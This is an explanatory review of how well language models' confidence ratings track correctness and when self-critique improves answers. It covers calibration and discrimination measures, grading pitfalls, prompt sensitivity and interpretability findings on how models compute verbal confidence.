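# How well language models' confidence ratings track correctness in different domains, and when self-critique helps

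## Confidence ratings and self-critique: the basic ideas

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers by predicting text one piece at a time. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so a user needs some other signal to decide whether to rely on an answer. One easy way to get one is to ask the model for a confidence rating, which is its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. Another is self-critique, in which the user asks the model to criticise its answer and write a better one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers studying self-critique had mostly skipped the obvious question of whether a model's confidence predicts that it will find an error and that its correction will succeed.

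Suppose a user asks a model, "Who was the third president of the United States?" The model answers "James Monroe" and, on request, puts its confidence at 85%. The user then shows the model its answer and asks it to look for mistakes. The model notes that Monroe took office in 1817, after Jefferson and Madison, and changes its answer to Thomas Jefferson, which is correct.

That exchange ends well, but the first answer was false and the 85% confidence rating was too high. The critique could also have approved Monroe, or replaced him with John Adams, which is also false. If the first answer had been Jefferson, the instruction to look for mistakes might have led the model to drop it. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts all such exchanges into four outcomes: the model keeps a right answer, spoils a right answer, corrects a wrong one, or fails to correct a wrong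 one. Accuracy rises only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils. The model isn't told whether its first answer is right, so it has to judge that answer before it can sensibly decide whether to change it. A confidence rating is one measure of that judgement.

### Where a confidence value comes from

The 85% in the example is a *stated confidence*, the number or phrase a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Many papers call this verbalized confidence. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, the simplest prompt Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried asks for an answer and the model's confidence in it. Their variants ask for step-by-step reasoning first, for several guesses with a probability on each, or for a rating in a fresh session where the answer is presented as someone's proposal. Kumaran and colleagues used ten verbal classes running from "No chance"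 to "Almost certain". These methods need only text input and output, so they work on commercial models whose internals are closed. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, and it is not guaranteed to reflect whatever produced the answer.

*Token probabilities* come from inside the model. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it writes an answer as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the whole string has probability 0.72. Long answers get low products merely for being long, so researchers often average the logarithms instead:

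$$\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave them, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Kumaran and colleagues use this average. The average for the two-token answer is about −0.16, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.85 per token.

This measure reflects how expected the wording was. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word follows naturally from the ones before it but the statement is false. The measure can also be too low for a true answer, because a model may split its probability between different wordings of it, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) raise this difficulty about open-ended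 answers in general.

*P(True)* is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The model first answers freely. A second prompt then repeats the question, presents the answer as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The experimenter reads off the probability the model assigns to "(A)". This is still a token probability, but it is the probability of a verdict on the answer, so it isn't split among the different ways of phrasing the answer.

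The remaining source needs no self-assessment at all. Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and *agreement among repeated samples* can serve as confidence. With M samples Ŷ₁, …, Ŷ_M and a chosen answer Ỹ, Xiong and colleagues compute

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

which is just the share of samples that match the chosen answer. If five runs of the presidents question produce Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, then Jefferson gets 0.4 and Monroe 0.2. The price is M runs of the model, and a mistake that the model repeats on every run gets full marks.

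These four values can differ for the same answer, so a finding about one does not necessarily hold for the others. Results are easy to misread when a summary refers only to "confidence".

### Two ways for a rating to be good

*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives ten answers, each with a confidence rating of 70%, and seven are right, its calibration on those answers is perfect. But the ratings are useless for finding the three errors, because all ten are the same.

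A different model gets the same seven right, stating 99% confidence in each, and states 90% confidence in each of the three wrong answers. It is poorly calibrated, since its confidence averages about 96% but its accuracy is 70%. But its *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, is perfect. Sending back every answer rated below 95% for revision would select only the three errors.

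The second model's fault is easier to repair. Once somebody has checked a batch of its answers, they can relabel its numbers, reading 99% as "almost surely right" and 90% as "almost surely wrong". Relabelling can't fix the first model's fault, because that model gives every answer the same number.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, behaved much like the first model when Xiong and colleagues had it reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its confidence was only 6.4 points above its accuracy, which looks excellent as a calibration result, but the ratings contained no information about which answers were wrong.

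Discrimination is therefore the property that matters for deciding what to revise. Psychologists who study metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking, call it metacognitive sensitivity. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe a loop of two processes, monitoring (judging how well a task is going) and control (changing what one does as a result). In these terms, a confidence rating reports the result of monitoring, and a revision is a form of control. They also warn that papers on language models often use "metacognition" for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it, whether or not anyone has measured the monitoring.

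Discrimination can differ between *domains* (subjects or types of task). *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) found that the confidence ratings of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro separated its right answers from its wrong ones well on applied and professional questions, but no better than chance on natural science.

### Self-critique and external feedback

*Self-critique* here means that a model reviews its own answer and may revise it, with no outside information about whether the answer was right. The usual technical name is intrinsic self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this procedure and concludes that models cannot yet correct their own reasoning this way.

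In their critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the common form of self-correction as three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response that uses the feedback. Some procedures skip the written feedback and prompt the model directly for a better answer. The survey's definition excludes choosing the most frequent of several independent samples, because no response is refined. Kamoi and colleagues treat this as a competing method that any critique procedure should outperform.

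*External feedback* is information from outside the model, such as the output of a program the model wrote, a proof checker's verdict, documents from a search engine, or the correct label. A failed test gives the model information it did not have when it wrote the code, whereas a critique by the same model adds only more computation and a different prompt.

Experiments can easily blur this line. Some early studies used the correct answers during correction, for example to decide when the model should stop revising. This removes the hard part, because the procedure never changes an answer that is already right. Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic because the correct answers aren't available in real use. A less obvious case is a system that gets a search engine only at the revision stage. Its accuracy may well rise, but the model could have used the search engine for its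 first answer too, so the gain is weak evidence that it can find its own mistakes. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line for the same reason.

### Early results, 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published the work on P(True) in July 2022. They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, maths problems and short programs. The largest model's answers were right far more often when it gave them a P(True) above 0.5 than they were overall. This gap was wider for larger models, which the team took as a sign that, as models grow, they get better at checking answers faster than they get better at producing them.

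Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for typical answers. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because the mistakes a model makes are the ones it rates as plausible. Showing the model five of its answers before asking it to judge one of them helped a lot on short-answer tasks, but less on tasks with long answers, such as programs.

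A year later, Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results for stated confidence. They tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight datasets. Most of the ratings fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy was often far lower. GPT-4 did best, but its average AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one) was only 62.7%, and guessing would give 50%. Measuring confidence by agreement among samples could work much better. On GSM8K, it raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 54.8% with a single stated number to 92.7% with five samples.

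I don't need to reconcile these findings by declaring one of them wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues used the probabilities computed by models that had mostly learned to predict text, while Xiong and colleagues used confidence ratings that the models wrote out as numbers. Even in the same model, one of these measures can be better than the other.

The hopeful case for self-critique dates from March 2023, when Madaan, Tandon and colleagues released *Self-Refine*. They had one model write an answer, write specific feedback on it, and use the feedback to revise it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. When GPT-4 wrote dialogue responses, its preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. Kamoi and colleagues object that the first drafts came from weak prompts, which left more for the revisions to fix.

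Maths was the exception. GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback step. On 94% of the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that "everything looks good", although about 25% of its first answers were wrong. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points. The model could correct some of its errors once they were pointed out, but it missed most of them on its own.

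### The claim

That maths result suggests more generally that if a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones in some domain, it has no basis there for deciding which to revise. In the earlier example of ten answers with seven right, a model that picks three to revise without regard to correctness will pick, on average, about two right answers and one wrong one. It could then spoil more right answers than it could fix wrong ones, and that ratio gets worse as the model gets better at the task.

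Stated this strictly, the claim is close to a truism. It becomes testable when we replace "can tell" with a measured confidence value. Critique should then help in domains where confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, and do little good or some harm in domains where it doesn't. The prediction would be wrong if critique failed to help in the first kind of domain or helped much in the second.

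A model may be able to detect that an answer is wrong without being able to correct it. Kumaran and colleagues found that the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, predicted fairly well whether the model would reject its own answer to a trivia question. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right only about a third of the time, and stated confidence was barely better than chance at predicting which changes would be right.

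Conversely, critique can work on a task where the ratings are poor, because the model can check an answer without a general sense of how reliable it is. Stav and colleagues gave five models logic puzzles called SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Finding such values is hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the conditions one by one. A second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average. The experiment measured accuracy but not stated confidence, so it can't show that the ratings on those puzzles were poor. It does show that revision can succeed without relying on them.

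## Measuring calibration and discrimination

To measure how good a model's confidence ratings are, a researcher needs to know the confidence value for each answer and whether the answer was right. Suppose a model answers ten questions using three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 0% |

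Five of the ten answers are right. Accuracy rises with confidence, so the ratings help somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. But the model is overconfident at 90% and 20%, and underconfident at 40%.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into K bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compute

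$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\right|$$

where N is the number of answers, n_k is the number in bin k, and acc_k and conf_k are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The gaps in the table are 15, 10 and 20 points, so ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models, therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. Here the difference is 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06, which is smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence at 40% offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

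The same cancellation can happen inside a bin. With only two bins, 0–50% and 50–100%, the answers at 40% and 20% confidence are in the same bin. Their mean confidence is 33%, and two of the six are right, which is also 33%. The bin's gap is therefore zero, and ECE drops to 0.06 even though the model hasn't changed.

Using very many bins causes the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model's ratings all lie close to 80% and every answer has its own bin, the accuracy in each bin is either 1 or 0. The gap between rating and accuracy is then about 0.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for incorrect ones, which gives an ECE of about 0.32 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a version of the measure that squares the gaps, that this bias becomes small in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number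 of answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

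Lower is better, and the ten answers score 0.196. If we group answers that have exactly the same confidence, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\text{conf}_k - \text{acc}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\text{acc}_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here a is the model's overall accuracy. Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far accuracy in the groups departs from overall accuracy, and it is zero if the ratings don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones at all. Uncertainty depends only on a. For the ten answers, the three terms give 0.021 − 0.075 + 0.25 = 0.196.

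To compute AUROC, pair every right answer with every wrong one and count a tie in confidence as half a win for the right answer:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

where c⁺ is the confidence of a random right answer and c⁻ that of a random wrong one. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer wins 16 of them, ties 7 and loses 2, which gives 19.5/25 = 0.78.

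### When the measures disagree

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) imagines two models taking the same test. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, reporting 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.074 | 1 |

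Model B's confidence differs from its accuracy by 5 points on 80% of its answers and by 60 points on the other 20%, which gives an ECE of 16 points. Model A has a lower ECE, but only Model B's ratings can be used to tell which answers are wrong.

Model B's Brier score is only slightly better than the uninformative model's, and a more accurate uninformative model could beat it. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence scores 0.0475, which is better than Model B's score. Its uncertainty term is small because it makes few errors. Differences in Brier score between models therefore partly reflect differences in accuracy.

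Cacioli concludes that ECE gives the wrong model the better score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, calling AUROC less interpretable than calibration measures and less useful for deployment. Which view is right depends on how the ratings are used. A person who sees "60%" next to one of Model B's answers will think it more likely right than wrong, but none of the answers with that rating are right. Calibration matters to that person, even though the ranking is enough for choosing which answers to revise.

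The relabelling described earlier corrects calibration without changing the ranking. In the ten-answer example, 90% becomes 75%, 40% becomes 50%, and 20% becomes 0%. ECE on those answers falls from 0.14 to 0. AUROC remains 0.78 because each right answer still ranks above, level with, or below the same wrong answers.

Temperature scaling does this with a formula. For a single confidence score c, it divides the log-odds by a constant T:

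$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With T = 2, each set of odds becomes its square root. A confidence of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. The other ratings rise from 40% to about 45% and from 20% to about 33%. ECE drops to 0.087, and AUROC again stays at 0.78. The Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.196 to 0.198, because squaring heavily penalizes the one gap that grew.

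Applying the same strictly increasing rescaling to every answer's final confidence score doesn't change AUROC. A rescaling that merges two ratings into one can change it by creating ties. Applying a temperature to the model's probabilities for every candidate token, before computing the score, can also change AUROC, because it can reorder answers to different questions.

### Separating self-monitoring from knowledge

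A model can get a high AUROC because the questions were easy to judge, even if it isn't good at judging itself. Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a model's ability at a task limits the information available for its confidence rating. If two models used their evidence equally well, the one with better evidence would still get the higher AUROC.

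Psychologists deal with this by using *meta-d'*, a measure from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Suppose a model has to say whether somebody has deleted a "the" from a sentence. Let H be the share of altered sentences that it labels altered, and F the share of intact sentences that it wrongly labels altered. Its ability at the task is

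$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With H = 84% and F = 16%, d' is about 2.

Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If the model's d' is 2 and its ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d' of 1.5, the ratio meta-d'/d', known as the M-ratio, is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information available for the decision, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost.

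Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium three such two-way tasks, with 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each model on each task. Every M-ratio was above 0.5 but clearly below 1. On the deleted-"the" task, GPT-5's d' was more than twice that of either other model, but the differences in M-ratio were too small or uncertain to settle whether they mattered in practice, so there was no clear evidence that GPT-5 was much better at judging its own performance. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that researchers have recently questioned whether the M-ratio is fully independent of ability and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

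Most questions people ask a chatbot don't fit this framework. For example, "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no pair of alternatives to tell apart, so H, F and d' are undefined. A researcher can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus, but Cacioli explains that d' and meta-d' then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the quality of the self-monitoring. An earlier version of his paper contained this mistake.

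The same objection seems to apply to *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which reports M-ratios from 0.62 to 0.92 for six models on multiple-choice questions and maths problems. Its formulas derive both quantities in the ratio from confidence values, cut at different thresholds. The paper also reports higher M-ratios when models rate their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.92 to 0.95. The ratings may really have improved, but the M-ratio is weak evidence of that here.

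Cacioli's replacement is *normalised mutual information*, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence values remove:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}, \qquad H(\text{correct}) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

The denominator is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right when you know only the model's overall accuracy a. The numerator is the average reduction in that uncertainty when you also know the model's confidence. In the ten-answer example, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. It is 0.81 bits within the 90% group, 1 bit within the 40% group, and 0 within the 20% group. The weighted average is 0.72 bits, so the ratings remove 0.28 bits, and dividing by the initial 1 bit gives a score of 0.28. Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 1.

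This works for any kind of question, but it has drawbacks. Small samples inflate the score because chance patterns look like information. Cacioli corrected for this by shuffling the confidence values 2,000 times to estimate the score chance would produce, then subtracting it. The measure also doesn't show whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. A model that assigned 60% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one would score 1, while its AUROC would be 0. Although the denominator adjusts for accuracy, the measure doesn't estimate what an ideal observer could have known, so it separates self-monitoring from knowledge less fully than meta-d' is meant to.

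Cacioli computed the information score for four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using average token log-probability as the confidence value. Scores on trivia questions ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Llama's accuracy by 26.3 points, from 47.8% to 74.0%, but Gemma's by only 17.4, from 62.7% to 80.1%. Across the four models, a higher score always went with a larger gain in accuracy. But AUROC ranked the models in the same order, so on this evidence the simpler measure would have worked just as well.

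### Bunched ratings and too few errors

All of these formulas assume that the data contain enough distinct ratings and enough mistakes. Current models often supply neither.

Dai and Wang found that, on a scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most common confidence ratings made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68.4% of its answers at 100, but only 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers with that rating were correct. This bunching leaves most ECE bins empty or nearly empty, so ECE depends heavily on one or two bins. It also creates many ties in the AUROC calculation.

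Some of Dai and Wang's figures are hard to reconcile. They report an overall accuracy of 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies that it was right on about 76% of the answers it rated below 100, hardly different from the 79% for answers it rated 100. If these proportions held within each question set, AUROC could not exceed about 0.57, but they report 0.79. The figures are averages over three sets, so unusual differences between the sets might explain part of the discrepancy. The bunching of ratings at 100 is a simple count and isn't affected, but I would not rely on the AUROC values.

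AUROC becomes harder to estimate precisely as models improve, because they make fewer errors. It is the average, across wrong answers, of the share of right answers that received higher confidence, with ties counted as half. With ten errors, a single one can therefore move AUROC by up to 0.1. A model that is right 95% of the time needs 2,000 questions to produce 100 errors.

The *Metacognitive Profile Atlas* shows how few errors an AUROC estimate can rest on. Cacioli gave 33 models up to 250 questions in each of six domains. The median combination of model and domain contained 20 errors, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than ten. More than a third of the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC were wider than 0.25, which is half the distance between guessing and a perfect score. GLM-5's AUROC of 0.818 on humanities questions was based on three errors.

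### Grading and parsing mistakes

The correctness labels can be wrong too. Researchers usually have a program grade free-text answers by comparing them with a list of accepted ones. The program in Cacioli's study looked first for an exact match and then for a sufficiently similar string, but it rejected right answers inside longer sentences. Compared with 1,200 human verdicts, it rejected 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's.

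This overturned a main finding of the paper's earlier versions, that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. The four models had ranked in exactly opposite orders on the two measures. After Cacioli changed the program to accept a listed answer anywhere in the response, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points, and its information score fell from 0.328, the highest of the four, to 0.206, the third highest. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one question set and was zero on another. Even the original result was weak evidence, since four models would fall into exactly the reverse order by chance one time in 24. The corrected program still makes mistakes. In a further check of responses from seven models, 18.4% of those it rejected were right.

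Grading mistakes do the most damage when the grader and the confidence method both respond to another factor, such as answer length, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Mistakes unrelated to the confidence values make AUROC noisier and tend to move it towards 0.5, but they don't favour any confidence method. A shared factor biases the result. For example, some popular graders, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, give longer answers lower scores, and the product of token probabilities also falls as answers get longer. The product then appears to predict errors when it is partly predicting length.

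To measure this effect, Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders on the same answers from four models. Under several of the word-overlap and text-similarity graders, answer length was competitive with real confidence methods. Under language-model judges, length came last. These judges also matched human verdicts most closely on 450 answers, so the researchers recommend them, provided someone checks them against human verdicts on each new task. They warn against using the same model to grade answers and rate confidence, because its mistakes in the two roles may coincide.

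The *Metacognitive Profile Atlas* contained an even simpler error. Cacioli's program searched each response for a confidence value and recorded 50 when it found none, which happened on 980 of 1,500 questions for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B. Version 1 of the paper treated these 50s as the model's own ratings and described an unusual kind of failure, with highly variable confidence and an AUROC of 0.530. On the 518 usable responses in which the model gave a rating, AUROC was 0.800.

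The default pulled the score close to chance because most pairs of right and wrong answers included it. The model had stated a rating on about 35% of the questions, so only about 12% of the pairs contained two real ratings. Two defaults always tie, which counts as 0.50. When a pair contains one default, the real rating is nearly always higher, but it belongs to the wrong answer about half the time, because accuracy was almost the same with and without a real rating. If 12% of pairs average 0.80 and 88% average 0.50, the total is 0.54, close to the published figure. The 0.80 may not hold for all the questions, since those on which the model stated a rating are not a random sample. Similar extraction errors can affect the answers in revision experiments.

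### How much the prompt matters

Even with correct labels and a working parser, the confidence value depends on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this directly on 20 combinations of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and four question sets. Each model answered the questions and stated a probability for each answer. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability.

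In one condition, the model received only the question and the label "Answer:". In another, it received the original prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and a probability. The original prompt raised the mean token score from 0.149 to 0.732. It also raised the token score's AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of the answers changed as well as the level of the scores. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both conditions, so it would appear to be the better signal with the bare question but the worse one with the original prompt.

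On average, this choice of prompt shifted the AUROC difference between the two signals by 0.189, which is more than the average difference of 0.145 under the bare question. For ECE, the average shift was 0.287 and the average difference was 0.304. Under each measure, the better signal changed with clear statistical support in 8 of the 20 combinations. Replacing ten-bin ECE with other estimators moved the difference much less, by at most 0.027 on average.

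Most of the effect came from the instruction to answer briefly. Asking for a probability barely changed the AUROC of the token score. This is probably because a model normally answers a bare question with a full sentence, so a terse answer gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong. In line with this, the AUROC shift averaged only 0.043 on multiple-choice questions, where both prompts asked for a single letter. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same shift as the small ones on free-text questions.

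Kim and Kang also tested stated confidence by writing an answer into the model's response and letting it fill in only the probability. On average, models rated the correct answer only 5.6 points higher than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model's attempt at the same question. The two ratings were equal in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer's was higher in 22%. The models did rate obviously wrong answers low, giving answers to unrelated questions 18% on average.

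The spelling of a correct answer affected its rating more than its correctness did. On trivia questions, a standard form of the right answer was rated 11.4 points higher than another accepted form. A plausible wrong answer was rated slightly higher than that other form. When a model had first answered wrongly, it rated its own wrong answer about as highly as the correct one.

These results come from hard questions, because a plausible wrong answer was available only where another model had failed. On such questions, a model's own accuracy was about 24%. Weak separation is less surprising when the model probably doesn't know the answer, but a confidence rating would be most useful on these questions.

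A comparison from September 2026 looks much more favourable to stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. They compared the confidence each model stated alongside its answer, a rating from a second call, which they label P(True), and the answer's agreement with three further samples. Their P(True) is a number the model reports, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used a token probability.

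| AUROC | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), as a reported number | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

With one disputed question removed, DeepSeek had made nine errors and Sonnet eight. One error can therefore move AUROC by 0.11 or more, so the small differences between stated confidence and P(True) mean little. Agreement scored lower by a wider margin because all three new samples repeated the mistake on four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement was far better than stated confidence for GPT-3.5 on maths problems. A slip in a calculation may well vary more from run to run than a false belief about a boxer does.

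Good discrimination again did not guarantee good calibration. DeepSeek's P(True) and the confidence it stated with its answers both ranked the answers well, but P(True) had an ECE of 0.133, against 0.029 for stated confidence. P(True) averaged 77.6%, although 90.9% of the answers were right.

Some labels were wrong here too. The automatic grading program counted 14 errors for DeepSeek, but four of those answers were right and one was to the disputed question. When a confident right answer is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers that the program had marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that it had accepted.

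They then asked for confidence in the same answers again with two reworded prompts, one of which asked for the probability of being wrong. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a cutoff of 80%. A system that revised only answers below the cutoff would revise those answers under one wording but not under another. Recalibration doesn't remove this dependence on the prompt. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction to token scores under one prompt and applied it under the other, the Brier score was worse in all 20 combinations than with a correction fitted under the prompt in use. A cutoff therefore has to be set using answers that the model rated under the same prompt the system will use.

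## How a model arrives at a confidence rating

Rewording a prompt can move a model's confidence rating by several points. This might be because the model makes up the number when asked, or because it has already judged the answer and reports that judgement with some noise. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* by altering a model's internal state while it rated its answers.

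### From the finished answer to the number

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token in the text, it holds a long list of numbers, called the token's *activation*, which each layer updates. A mechanism called attention lets a token's activation take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, and a list of ten verbal confidence classes, and it ended with "Confidence:". The model then had to name a class without any reasoning. Its ratings were moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71.

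The line break comes after the answer but before any request for a rating, so the model computes its activation there with no information that a request will follow. If the model evaluated its answer only on request, that activation would contain no confidence signal to manipulate.

To look for one, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers with the highest ratings and for 25 with the lowest. The difference between the averages gives a direction v, which they could add to the activation h at any token:

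$$v = \mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here α sets how much of v is added or subtracted. All 50 answers were correct, so v captures a difference in confidence rather than correctness. Adding v at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. The same intervention worked at the final colon, but only in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

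In a swap experiment, the researchers took the line-break activation from a question with a low rating and inserted it into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings caused less change, so the effect depended on the confidence level of the question that supplied the activation. This makes it unlikely that the line break affects ratings only because it might hold a summary of the answer, so that changing it disrupts everything downstream.

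The researchers traced how information from the answer reaches the rating by blocking attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the line break after the answer to the answer itself changed about 20% of ratings, mostly when the block covered layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed about 21%, at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the colon directly to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. So information from the answer moves first to the line break and then to the colon, and the last layer turns the colon's activation into a rating.

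The model also uses information from outside the stored signal. When the researchers replaced the answer tokens with uninformative averages, confidence dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the line break's original activation at layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence. In the longer prompt, blocking every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and allowing only the line break to attend to it reduced that to 40%. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored signal the dominant pathway. That claim is somewhat stronger than these figures support, though restoring one token at one layer would probably understate the signal's role. They found the same general pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on maths and multiple-choice questions.

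### First-order and second-order confidence

Researchers who study human decisions explain confidence in two ways. In a *first-order* account, confidence reflects the strength of the signal that produced the choice. In a *second-order* account, a second process evaluates the choice using information at least partly independent of that signal.

Suppose a model is asked who the third US president was, gives Monroe a probability of 0.5, Jefferson 0.3 and Adams 0.2, and answers "Monroe". A first-order confidence rating would come from that 0.5. That rating could be low, but it couldn't show that Jefferson was the better answer, because the same probabilities rank Monroe first. A second-order process might read the finished answer, connect Monroe with the year 1817, and cut the confidence to 10%. Self-critique needs something like this, because otherwise the model has no grounds for rejecting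 the answer it just ranked highest.

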